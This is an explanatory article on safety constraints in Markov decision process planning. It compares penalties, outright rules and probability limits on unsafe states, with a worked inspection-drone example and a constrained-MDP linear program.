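# Safety constraints in Markov decision process planning and the restoring of safe states

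## Markov decision processes, safe states and a worked example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when the outcome of each one is uncertain. Engineers and researchers use it to plan for robots, aircraft, industrial plants and warehouses. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) traces the name to Richard Bellman's 1957 book.

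Solving a plain MDP means finding the way of acting that has the highest expected reward or the lowest expected cost. The solution takes safety into account only if the designer penalizes accidents in the reward or cost, and even then it sets no explicit limit on how often they happen. Vermaelen, Dinh and Holvoet, in *A Survey on Probabilistic Planning and Temporal Scheduling with Safety Guarantees*, therefore list the plain MDP among the frameworks that provide no explicit guarantee. Planning under safety constraints adds such a guarantee. It also has to provide a way back to safe states, because a machine in an uncertain world will sometimes leave them however good the plan is.

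### The model and its policies

A state contains all the information that matters for the next decision. For a drone, Vermaelen and colleagues define it by properties such as location, height and battery level. Each state has a set of available actions. For every state s and action a, the model gives the probability p(j | s, a) that the next state is j, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all j. Each action has a cost c(s, a), such as the minutes it takes. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

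"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A drone that a gust has blown off its route and a drone that has steered badly are in the same state if both can take the same actions and each action has the same outcome probabilities for both. If the past does affect the probabilities, the designer has to include the relevant history in the state.

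A policy is a rule for acting. Under a deterministic policy each state has one action. Under a randomised policy a state has probabilities instead, so that a drone in a certain position might turn back on 30% of occasions and carry on in the other 70%. The usual yardstick for a policy is its expected total cost from a starting state s:

J(s) = E[ c(S₀, A₀) + c(S₁, A₁) + c(S₂, A₂) + … ], with S₀ = s

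Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes under the policy. The total stays finite if the costs eventually stop. This happens in a task with an end, because the system reaches a final state that it never leaves and where it incurs no further cost. For processes without an end, planners often multiply later costs by increasing powers of a discount factor below 1, so that distant costs add little to the total.

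Randomising brings no advantage when there is only one total to optimise. Puterman and Chan prove this for a single step. The expected result of a randomised choice is a weighted average of the actions' expected results, and an average cannot be better than the best of them. The proof does not apply once a second quantity, such as the chance of a crash, has its own limit, and a randomised policy can then do better than every deterministic one.

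### Two meanings of "unsafe"

The designer first chooses a safe set, the states in which the system should stay. All other states are unsafe. A deviation is an exit from the safe set, whether caused by a chance outcome, an outside event or an error in the model, and recovery is a return to the safe set. A dead end is an unsafe state from which no policy leads back to the safe set.

An unsafe state may therefore be permanent or recoverable. Vermaelen and colleagues give the examples of a fatal crash, which is permanent, and a drone with a low battery, which can still fly home before the battery is empty. They suggest that a designer might tolerate a low battery with a higher probability than coming too close to people or machines. A single strict limit on both kinds of state will forbid many harmless visits to recoverable states, but a limit loose enough to allow those visits will also allow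 too many crashes.

Definitions of a dead end vary a little. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) define it as a state from which the probability of reaching the goal is zero under every policy. A drone that has landed in a field with a flat battery would qualify, even though it may be considered safe. If crashing is the only way to fail, the definition based on the goal and the one based on the safe set identify the same state. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also distinguishes a dead end for one policy from a dead end under all policies. For example, if a drone's policy is to hover whenever it has lost its route, being off the route is a dead end for that policy, although a better policy would get the drone home.

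In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that damage will never follow. They call a state critical if such a guarantee is still possible but at least one available action would cause damage or lose the guarantee. Their test case is a simplified gas turbine whose combustion chamber hums at high output, and heavy humming damages it. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, and the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step. From a fuel level of 0.9, the humming grows nearly tenfold before it begins to fall, even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step. The turbine can therefore be earning a high reward when damage is already inevitable.

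### The probability of ever reaching a dead end

Fix a policy, and write r(s) for the probability that a system starting in state s ever reaches a dead end. In a dead end, r is 1. In a safe final state it is 0, because the system never leaves. From any other state the system takes one step and arrives in exactly one next state j, with probability p(j | s, a), where a is the action that the policy prescribes in s. From j onwards the chance of a dead end is r(j), whatever came before, by the Markov assumption. Multiplying each chance of arrival by the risk from there, and adding up, gives

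r(s) = Σⱼ p(j | s, a) × r(j)

So the risk in a state is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For a randomised policy, the average also covers the actions.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) defines risk in this way, with "error states" in place of dead ends, and shows that it is an expected total. The system scores 1 for ending in an error state and 0 for everything else. It can end in an error state only once, so its total is either 0 or 1, and the expected total is the probability that it equals 1. Risk therefore has the same mathematical form as expected minutes or fuel, and the same methods apply to it. The discount factor has to be 1, or late errors would count for less than early ones.

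The equations, one for each state, form a linear system. This system has a unique solution if we first set r to 0 in every state from which no dead end is reachable. This is a standard theorem, which *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates for the probability of reaching any chosen set of states. Without this step, the solution may not be unique. For example, if a drone hovers in one place forever, the equation for its risk is r = r, which every number satisfies, although the correct value is 0.

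When the policy is not fixed, the smallest achievable risk satisfies the same recursion, with a minimum over the available actions. Kolobov and colleagues obtain this risk by maximising the probability of reaching the goal, P\*(s), and interpret 1 − P\*(s) as the smallest probability of running into a dead end from s.

### An inspection drone

A drone starts on course and has to inspect a structure. The model has four states: on course, off course, finished and crashed. The safe set contains "on course" and "finished". "Off course" is unsafe but allows recovery, and "crashed" is a dead end.

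| State | Action | Minutes | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| On course | inspect | 1 | finished 0.8, off course 0.2 |
| Off course | press on | 1 | finished 0.9, crashed 0.1 |
| Off course | recover | 2 | on course 0.99, crashed 0.01 |

The figures are illustrative. The agent has a choice in only one state, so there are two deterministic policies: always press on when off course, or always recover.

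Pressing on is simple to work out because the flight ends after at most two steps. The risk is 0.1 off course and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%, from the start. The expected number of minutes follows from the same reasoning about the next step, with the duration of the action added. Lancaster University's *Markov chains* contains the derivation for the case in which every step takes one unit of time. The drone always spends one minute on course and, with probability 0.2, one more minute off course, so the expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 minutes.

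Recovering creates a loop, since the drone may go off course again after it has returned. Writing r(on) and r(off) for the two unknown risks:

r(on) = 0.2 × r(off)

r(off) = 0.01 + 0.99 × r(on)

Substituting the expression for r(off) into the equation for r(on) gives r(on) = 0.002 + 0.198 × r(on), so r(on) = 0.002/0.802, about 0.25%. The 0.198 is the probability that the drone strays, gets back and has to start the task over. The times in minutes satisfy t(on) = 1 + 0.2 × t(off) and t(off) = 2 + 0.99 × t(on), so t(on) = 1.4/0.802, about 1.75 minutes.

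| Policy when off course | Crash probability from the start | Crash probability once off course | Expected minutes from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press on | 2% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Always recover | 0.25% | 1.25% | 1.75 |

Recovery makes a crash eight times less likely and lengthens the average flight by about 33 seconds. A randomised policy that chooses the action by a fair coin toss whenever the drone is off course falls between the two, with a crash probability of 1.22% and an average flight time of 1.44 minutes.

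No policy can reduce the probability of a crash below 0.25%, because recovering is the less risky action in the only state with a choice. By the definitions of Hans and colleagues, the drone is in a supercritical state from the moment it sets off, because no policy can guarantee that it will never crash. A designer can limit the probability of a crash, but could rule one out only by keeping the drone on the ground.

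The minutes are counted until the drone finishes or crashes. If they were counted until the job was complete, a crashed drone's time would be infinite, and even a small chance of an infinite time makes the average infinite. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two criteria from the literature that avoid this. Both give priority to the probability of reaching the goal, but one assigns failed runs zero cost, while the other counts their costs up to the point where the goal is out of reach. For pressing on, stopping the clock at the crash gives the 1.2 minutes above, whereas counting crashed flights as zero gives 1.16, so that crashes improve the average. Even the 1.2 figure includes no penalty for a crash, and a planner that minimised minutes alone would always press on.

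### Questions that the drone raises

Suppose that the owner accepts a crash on at most 1% of flights. Always pressing on exceeds this limit, while always recovering stays far below it and may be slower than necessary. The owner could add a penalty for crashes and hope that the highest-scoring policy is safe enough, or could make the limit a constraint. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a constraint. Its goal is to find the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose probability of ever reaching a failure state is at most a given threshold. If no policy meets the threshold, as would happen here at 0.1%, the goal becomes to minimize risk, and payoff is used only to choose between policies that share the lowest risk.

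At take-off, a policy of always recovering has a risk of 0.25%. Once the drone is off course, the risk of recovering is 1.25% and the risk of the alternative is 10%, so no policy can meet a new 1% limit applied from that point. One view is that the limit covers the whole flight, and a drone that strays by bad luck has used up some of the allowed risk. Another is that a limit is of little use if it stops applying after the first mishap. The designer also has to decide whether the inspection policy should bring the drone back or a separate recovery policy should take over.

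Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but a drone with 1,000 locations, 50 heights and 101 battery levels has just over five million states. Trying every policy is impractical, since even thirty states with two actions each allow more than a billion deterministic policies. *Faster Algorithms for Quantitative Analysis of Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lists linear programming and strategy iteration, which improves a policy round by round, among the classical methods. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes value iteration, which applies the recursion repeatedly to a first guess. If the unknown risks start at 0, the values rise towards the answer. A variant also starts them at 1 and lets the values fall, giving an upper bound as well as a lower one. For the recovering drone, ten sweeps put the crash probability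 from the start state between 0.249% and 0.280%. However, each sweep must update every state, and planning under a limit on risk is harder than only minimising risk.

All of these results assume that the 0.01 in the table is correct. Vermaelen and colleagues point out that such probabilities are estimated from earlier flights, and that some uncertainty remains even after many flights. If the recovery manoeuvre actually ends in a crash 5 times in 100, a drone that always attempts recovery crashes on 1.23% of its flights, and the policy breaks the 1% limit it seemed to meet easily.

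## Outright rules about forbidden, required and restored conditions

An outright rule names something that the system must never do, must always do or must put right afterwards, and no amount of reward justifies an exception. Unlike the drone owner's 1% limit on the chance of a crash, it doesn't set an acceptable probability of failure.

### The case for rules

A penalty for accidents lowers a plan's score but does not rule the plan out. If the reward for the task is large enough, the highest-scoring plan will still include an accident, so the designer has to check the penalty again whenever the task or its reward changes. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a paper on learning agents, likewise notes that a method that influences an agent only through its reward gives no safety guarantee.

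Rules are also easier to write down. A person can forbid a program to delete files without a backup, and doesn't need to estimate a probability or decide what a file is worth. Weld and Etzioni (1994) argue in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* that rules can also take less computation. A planner that scores every outcome has to search for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. With rules, it can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule. They concede that their rules can express less than a full scoring of outcomes.

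A rule against ever causing an accident depends only on whether an accident is possible, so an error in the accident's estimated probability does not matter unless the true value or the estimate is zero. If no plan can obey the rules, the planner can report this before the machine moves.

### Conditions to leave alone and conditions to put back

Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Their examples include a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a program that is told to free disk space and deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

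The setting is classical planning, where the agent knows the initial state completely, only the agent changes the world, and every action has one predictable result. A plan is then a fixed sequence of n actions. W₀ is the state of the world when the agent receives its command, Wⱼ is the state after action j, and W ⊨ C means that condition C is true in W. C may contain variables, and Cθ is C with particular objects filled in.

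A plan satisfies **dont-disturb(C)** if, for every step j from 1 to n and every choice of objects θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

If a condition C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action. To protect files, C could be "f is on tape or f exists", so that a file f may disappear only if the tape holds a copy. The agent does not have to correct violations that already existed. If the rule is that files must not be readable and one file is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable.

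As a result, dont-disturb rules can never contradict each other. An agent that does nothing breaks none of them, as long as nothing else changes the world.

Some conditions matter only at the end. A program may unpack a compressed file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again. A plan for goal G satisfies **restore(C)** if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Here Wₙ is the final state, and the last clause makes an exception where the goal contradicts the condition. For example, if the user asks for an unpacked file, the agent does not have to pack it again.

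Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. An agent must refuse a command to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files, but it carries out a command even if the only way to do so leaves a file unpacked. Restore is therefore a best-effort requirement. Its definition exempts only goals that directly contradict the condition, so a plan that cannot restore the condition for any other reason still violates the rule, even though the agent executes it.

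### Four repairs for a dangerous action

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. Deleting paper.tex, for instance, breaks the file rule if the tape holds no copy. The time for this check grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule. When the planner finds a threat, it has four possible responses:

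- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner accepts the action. An action that makes a file readable does no new damage if the file was readable from the start.
- **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a certain condition, and the planner can add the goal of making that condition false beforehand. If closing a drawer breaks a cup only when the cup sticks out, the planner first moves the cup.
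- **Evade.** The planner arranges for the rule to remain true in another way. It copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
- **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

For paper.tex, the planner can only evade or refuse. It cannot disavow the deletion because the file exists at the start, and it cannot confront the deletion because the deletion is unconditional. Refusing leaves fewer plans to consider, which may speed up the search, but it may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

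### Planning first and cleaning up afterwards

The planner first looks for a plan that reaches the goal and obeys every dont-disturb rule, ignoring the restore rules. It then checks the effects of that plan's actions against the restore rules. If an effect upsets a condition that was true at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal to make it true again, but it adds none for a condition that was already false. An effect on a whole class of objects, such as unpacking every file in a folder, produces a clean-up goal for each object that the agent has to put back.

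The planner then extends the plan to meet these goals. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when crumbs from a kitchen counter fall on a clean floor, so the planner checks each new action too. It can plan to sweep the floor afterwards or to catch the crumbs as they fall. When it runs out of ways to meet a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

Weld and Etzioni explain how this can fail. Suppose two actions would each reach the goal, but one leaves a permanent mess and the other leaves none. Phase one may choose the messy action because it ignores tidiness, and phase two then cannot clean up the mess. The planner could revise its first choice, but it might have to search every way of reaching the goal. If the clean-up goal is impossible, it might also search forever.

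They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, and they give two reasons. Most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and they conjecture that a planner can usually meet clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. The first reason is much weaker for aircraft and heavy machinery, where a crash is irreversible. A planner that does not consider restoration until phase two may already have chosen actions that make it impossible.

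Restore also differs from recovery as defined for the drone. A restore rule refers to the condition of the world when the command arrived, whereas recovery leads to a safe set chosen by the designer. If a gust has blown the drone off course before the command arrives, a restore rule gives it no reason to return. A restore rule also does not require the agent to clean up after others, while a recovering drone has to correct a deviation whatever caused it. Weld and Etzioni considered extending both rules to damage by other agents, but doubted that this would work well because the agent does not know what other users are trying to do and might tidy away work in progress.

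### Rules inside a Markov decision process

Weld and Etzioni ended their paper by asking how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, responded by combining explicit safety rules with MDPs. They introduced four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, and modified the standard algorithms for computing optimal policies so that the resulting policy obeys the constraints.

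Outright rules can apply to actions or to states. A planner forbids an action in a state by deleting it from the actions available there, and requires an action by deleting all the others. To forbid a state, the planner has to delete every action that has a nonzero probability of leading there. If this leaves another state without actions, that state becomes forbidden too, and the planner repeats the step until no more states become forbidden. To require a state, the planner has to find a policy that reaches it with probability 1, which excludes policies that circle elsewhere forever.

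After the deletions, the ordinary algorithm can choose the best of the remaining actions, and it ignores deleted actions however high their reward. For rules that forbid, the deletions rule out no acceptable policy, because any policy that could reach a state and take a deleted action there would have some chance of breaking a rule. The best policy among the remaining actions is therefore also the best among all policies that obey the rules.

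Pynadath and Tambe prove that their algorithm computes a correct policy for a given model and set of rules. If the model omits a possible outcome, or a rule doesn't describe the harm people want to avoid, the machine can still cause that harm.

The same two researchers had practical experience with such rules. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that served a research group at the University of Southern California for over six months. Each member had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. An MDP determined when Friday should decide alone and when it should ask its user. An earlier approach, which made a single rigid choice between deciding and asking, had failed dramatically.

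The MDP ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of such decisions, which Scerri and colleagues report were consistently sensible. However, some users wanted more control, for example to make sure that Friday handed certain decisions to them. The researchers therefore added safety constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions.

The deployment shows that MDP planning could run in an office for months and that its users had a practical need for firm rules. It is weaker evidence about physical safety, because a wrong decision leads to a missed meeting or an unwanted lunch. An assistant can also usually ask its user, even if the answer comes late, so a rule against acting alone still leaves it an option. An aircraft in trouble may have no such harmless option.

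Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues later applied Asimov's first two laws to teams of people and agents in *Asimovian Multiagents* (2007). They point out that a designer has to define "harm" concretely for each system, and that agents have to apply the laws with uncertain information. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues block actions based on what has happened so far as well as the present state. Such a rule could keep a drone on the ground after each flight until it has recharged.

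### A robot planner that requires every outcome to be safe

Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, model uncertain outcomes without their probabilities, which they consider hard to estimate when outcomes are rare. They accept that an MDP would be better if accurate probabilities were available. Their planner extends Tumato, a tool that turns a description of a robot, its goals and its safety rules into logical constraints. A general-purpose solver then looks for a policy that satisfies all the constraints in every valid state.

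Each action has one intended effect and may have alternative effects. When the robot drives to a workstation, it is supposed to arrive, but it may remain in the corridor because something blocks the workstation. The planner counts only on intended effects to reach the goal, but it checks all effects for safety. Its test for an action a in state s is

allowed(a, s) ⇔ every possible effect of a in s satisfies every state rule

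A state rule describes a condition that should always hold. The test case is a factory robot that carries workpieces on a conveyor belt and shares the floor with people. One rule requires the belt to be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, because a moving belt could drop its load. If the robot is at a workstation with the belt running, it must stop the belt before it does anything else. It may not even start driving and stop the belt at the same time, since the driving might take effect first.

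The planner took two to three seconds on a laptop-class processor for a model with 32 states and 8 actions, and about 75 seconds for one with 2,688 states and 18 actions. The planner runs before the robot starts, so the robot then only has to look up its action.

The same test applies when the robot is already in an unsafe state, for instance because someone has pushed it. The next state must be safe, so a solution exists only if the robot can restore safety in one step. If several actions would do so, the planner chooses the quickest or lowest-cost one. If the robot is in the corridor while the belt is running, it stops the belt.

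One step is often too few to restore a safe state. For example, a drone may be both below its minimum height and outside its permitted area. The planner rejects climbing first because the drone would still be outside the area, and rejects flying back first because the drone would still be too low. It then reports that no solution exists, although the two harmless manoeuvres together would solve the problem. Vermaelen (2023), in *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments*, writes that the factory case raised the question of recovery over several actions, and leaves it to future work. Weld and Etzioni's restore rule allows any number of clean-up actions because it checks only the final state. A path constraint, which applies to the whole sequence of states, could allow several steps and still set a deadline.

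### The drone under an outright rule

Once off course, the inspection drone risks a crash whether it presses on (10%) or recovers (1%). Three versions of an outright rule give the following results:

| Rule | Permitted on course | Permitted off course |
|---|---|---|
| Every next state must be in the safe set | nothing | nothing |
| No action may risk a crash in the next step | inspect | nothing |
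| No crash may ever become possible | nothing | nothing |

The strictest versions keep the drone on the ground, because inspecting may take it off course, where every action may end in a crash. The rule that covers only the next step lets the drone take off, but after a gust the drone has no permitted action. Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner would detect this during planning and return no policy, because it needs an action for every valid state.

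Their grid example has the same difficulty. A robot crosses a square of 25 cells whose outer cells are unsafe, and each move may take it one cell off course. In many inner cells, no move is safe. Unless the designer declares that the robot will never be in those cells, the planner finds no policy.

The drone's designer could similarly declare a crash during recovery too rare to list. Recovering would then lead only to "on course", and the planner would permit it if the rule covered only crashes. Pressing on would remain forbidden, so the drone would always recover. The model would contain no crash, but the real drone would still crash on about one flight in 400. By leaving an outcome off the list, the designer in effect sets an unstated limit on its probability.

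### Rankings and fallbacks

Defenders of rules can reply that the example shows only that rules need a ranking or a fallback. Weld and Etzioni already had a ranking, and Vermaelen suggests weighting rules by severity. If "do not crash" ranks above "stay on course", the rules allow the drone to set off even though it might stray.

A ranking settles conflicts between different rules, but it does not help when every available action may break the same rule, as when the drone is off course. The drone then needs a fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a safety component, called a shield, that can choose the optimal action when no action is safe enough. For the drone, the least unsafe action is to recover. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, considers an agent that cannot find a policy whose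 side effects it knows to be safe. The agent asks the user about as few further side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. This works for an office assistant, and for a drone before take-off. In a gust there may be no time to ask, and permission would not make either action less likely to end in a crash.

Choosing the least unsafe action requires the probabilities that outright rules were supposed to make unnecessary. To prefer recovering, the planner has to compare a 1% risk with a 10% risk. If safety keeps strict priority, even the smallest difference in risk determines the choice. The drone would choose a two-hour recovery over a one-minute one to lower the chance of a crash by one in a million. In the original example it would always recover, even for an owner who accepts a 1% risk in exchange for faster flights, because an outright rule doesn't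 let the planner use that allowance.

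## A price on unsafe states or a limit on the chance of reaching them

A planner can use the owner's 1% allowance in two ways. The owner can set a penalty for a crash, say 40 minutes, and let the planner minimise the total of flight time and crash penalties. Or the owner can set the 1% as a limit, and the planner looks for the fastest policy that respects it. The owner therefore chooses either how many minutes avoiding a crash is worth or how probable a crash may be, and the calculation determines the other.

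### The case for a price

If a crash costs D minutes, the planner minimises

expected minutes + D × probability of a crash

The designer only has to add a penalty D on entry to "crashed", and the standard algorithms for MDPs can then minimise the single expected total. As with any such total, some deterministic policy is optimal. The planner can also always return a policy, whereas no policy for the drone can meet a limit of 0.1% on the chance of crashing.

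Setting the same price at every site also prevents more crashes for the same total flight time. Suppose an owner instead limits the chance of a crash to 1% at each of two sites. One drone may then spend 100 minutes for every crash it avoids, while the other passes up chances to avoid a crash for 10 minutes. With a common price, both drones stop adding flight time for safety at the same number of minutes per crash avoided.

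The airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X uses this approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it as a successor to TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS by hand, but for ACAS X they modeled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP, with a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for alerting the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer solves the model in advance, and the aircraft carries the result as a table. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published the standard for the airliner version in 2018.

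ACAS X's developers adjusted the penalties used in its optimisation and simulated large numbers of encounters until both the probability of a collision and the number of alerts were acceptable. The penalties are not estimates of what a collision is worth in money or lives.

A price is more natural when failure has a known cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a music fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a regular flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the ticket, so the fan should take the regular flight. But for climbers on Mount Everest, the paper treats the price of death as infinite. Every route then has an infinite expected cost, so the planner has to rank routes by the probability of success and use ordinary costs only to break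 ties. Kolobov and colleagues also show that a high enough finite price gives the same policy.

### How a price can mislead the planner

Even a simple finite price has an odd consequence. Kolobov and colleagues imagine a state with a single action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise ends in a dead end. The action costs ε(D + 1). The expected total is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

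With a penalty of D = 100 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 100.01. The state counts as worse than a dead end, even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. Raising D does not help because the total rises with it. The remedy is to cap the cost of every state at D. An agent that expects a cost of D or more gives up and incurs D instead. This suits the music fan, who can stay at home, but an aircraft in flight can give up only if it has somewhere to land.

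A price can also reward early failure. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, compare two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal and costs 20. The risky route reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of only 5. With a failure price of 10, the risky route has an expected cost of

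0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

The planner chooses the risky route over the safe one, although the risky route fails more often and takes longer when it succeeds. Its failures accumulate little penalty because they happen early. In this example, any penalty on unsafe states above about 11.7 makes the planner choose the safe route, but a designer cannot easily find such a threshold in a model with thousands of states.

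Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, object more generally to penalties for unsafe states. They planned for a team of human and robot first responders in a city, using a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the current state directly and has to work with the probabilities of the possible states. They found that large penalties did not lead to good solutions even in a relatively simple problem. Vermaelen and colleagues explain that with a very high penalty, the system may avoid a slightly risky state even if that means making no progress at all. If the designer lowers the penalty, the system can switch from too cautious to too risky.

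The inspection drone makes this switch between penalties of 31 and 32 minutes per crash. At 31 minutes it always presses on and crashes on 2% of flights, while at 32 minutes it always recovers and crashes on 0.25%. No penalty gives a crash rate near the 1% that the owner would accept.

A fixed price can also stop working when conditions change. Suppose the owner sets the price at 40 minutes, which makes the drone always recover, and stronger wind then doubles the chance of leaving the course from 0.2 to 0.4. Recovering now takes much longer on average, because the drone often strays again. With the price included, always pressing on averages 1.4 + 40 × 0.04 = 3.0 minutes, while always recovering averages about 3.25. The planner therefore gives up recovery in the stronger wind, and the crash probability rises from 0.25% to 4%.

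A defender of prices can reply that if a crash is really as bad as losing 40 minutes, the planner's choice is correct because the extra recovery time is no longer worth it. This is convincing for a cheap drone over an empty field, but much less so if the owner chose 40 because it gave an acceptable crash rate in calm weather, which is how designers often choose such numbers.

### The case for a limit

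With a limit, the owner sets the acceptable probability of failure directly instead of adjusting a penalty by trial and error. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* notes that the relation between a penalty and the resulting probability of failure is unclear. In the stronger wind, a planner with a 1% limit would have the drone recover about 94% of the times it strays, keeping the crash probability at 1%.

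A limit also avoids measuring harm and output on the same scale. Geibel and Wysotzki consider a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure becomes too high. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it is inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield when human lives are at stake.

A weakness of this moral argument is that any limit above the lowest achievable risk also implies a price, because it allows some additional accidents in return for better performance. The owner who allows a 1% risk instead of 0.25% has made this trade even if nobody calculates the price. But a limit lets people decide in terms of accident frequency, which an operator or regulator can compare with past records.

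A limit on risk can also allow more reward than a policy that minimises risk. *A decentralized approach to multi-agent planning in the presence of constraints* sets such a limit for teams of unmanned vehicles. Its planner maximises reward while keeping the probability of breaking a constraint below a set threshold.

### The constrained MDP as a linear program

In a constrained MDP, the planner optimises one expected total while keeping others within limits. Vermaelen and colleagues recommend Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* as a thorough treatment. When the model is known and finite, a planner can solve the problem as a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such programs routinely.

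The unknowns are not the policy's probabilities but its occupancy measure. Write x(s, a) for the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s during one run. These numbers have to be consistent with each other. A system leaves every non-final state as often as it enters it, so for each such state s

Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + Σ p(s | s′, a′) × x(s′, a′)

where the last sum covers all states s′ and actions a′, and start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other. The left side is the expected number of departures from s. The right side is the expected number of arrivals, including the start of the run. Planners call these the flow equations, because the same bookkeeping applies to water in a network of pipes.

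The expected cost of a run is Σ c(s, a) × x(s, a), and the program minimises this sum. The limit adds one row. Let d(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads directly to a dead end, and δ the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching one. Then

Σ d(s, a) × x(s, a) ≤ δ

None of the x(s, a) may be negative. Once the program has found them, the policy is easy to read off. In each state it takes an action with a probability equal to that action's share of the departures:

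probability of a in s = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

In a state that the policy never visits, all the x(s, a) are zero, and any action will do.

The drone has only three unknowns. Let I be the expected number of times that it inspects, P the number of times that it presses on and R the number of times that it recovers. The whole program is

minimise I + P + 2R

on course: I = 1 + 0.99R

off course: P + R = 0.2I

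limit: 0.1P + 0.01R ≤ 0.01

with I, P and R not negative. The drone is on course once at take-off and again after every successful recovery, and it goes off course on a fifth of its attempts to inspect.

Substituting the flow equations into each other leaves R as the only unknown. The number of times the drone presses on is P = 0.2 − 0.802R, the crash probability is 0.02 − 0.0702R, and the flight time is 1.2 + 2.188R. Recovery makes the flight longer, so the optimal R is the smallest value that satisfies the limit, R = 0.01/0.0702 ≈ 0.1425. This gives I ≈ 1.141 and P ≈ 0.0858.

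When the drone is off course, it should therefore press on with probability 0.0858/(0.0858 + 0.1425), about 0.376, and recover otherwise. The crash probability is then exactly 1%, and the average flight takes 1.51 minutes. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit is to recover every time, which makes the average flight 14 seconds longer, at 1.75 minutes.

The form of the program also explains why the drone randomises in just one state. A linear program always has an optimal solution with no more nonzero unknowns than constraints, not counting the requirement that unknowns not be negative. The flow equations supply one constraint for each state, which is enough for one action in each. The limit adds one more constraint, which allows a second action in one state. With two limits, the policy might need two additional actions.

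Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite Altman's proof that some optimal policy depends only on the present state if the length of a run is bounded and at least one policy satisfies the limit. They also point out that the linear program needs a known model, and that it is unclear how to extend it to a very large or continuous set of states.

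### The price hidden in the limit

Each additional recovery lengthens the drone's expected flight by 2.188 minutes and lowers the expected number of crashes by 0.0702. Avoiding one crash therefore takes 2.188/0.0702 ≈ 31.2 minutes of flight time. At this price, pressing on and recovering are equally good:

| Policy when off course | Crash probability | Minutes | Total at a price of 25 | Total at a price of 31.17 | Total at a price of 40 |
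|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press on | 2% | 1.20 | 1.70 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Press on with probability 0.376 | 1% | 1.51 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Always recover | 0.25% | 1.75 | 1.81 | 1.82 | 1.85 |

When unsafe states have a price, the randomised policy is never the only best choice. Pressing on is best if the price is below 31.17 minutes, and recovering is best if it is above. At exactly 31.17 minutes, every mixture of the two has the same total, so the planner still needs the limit to determine how often to do each.

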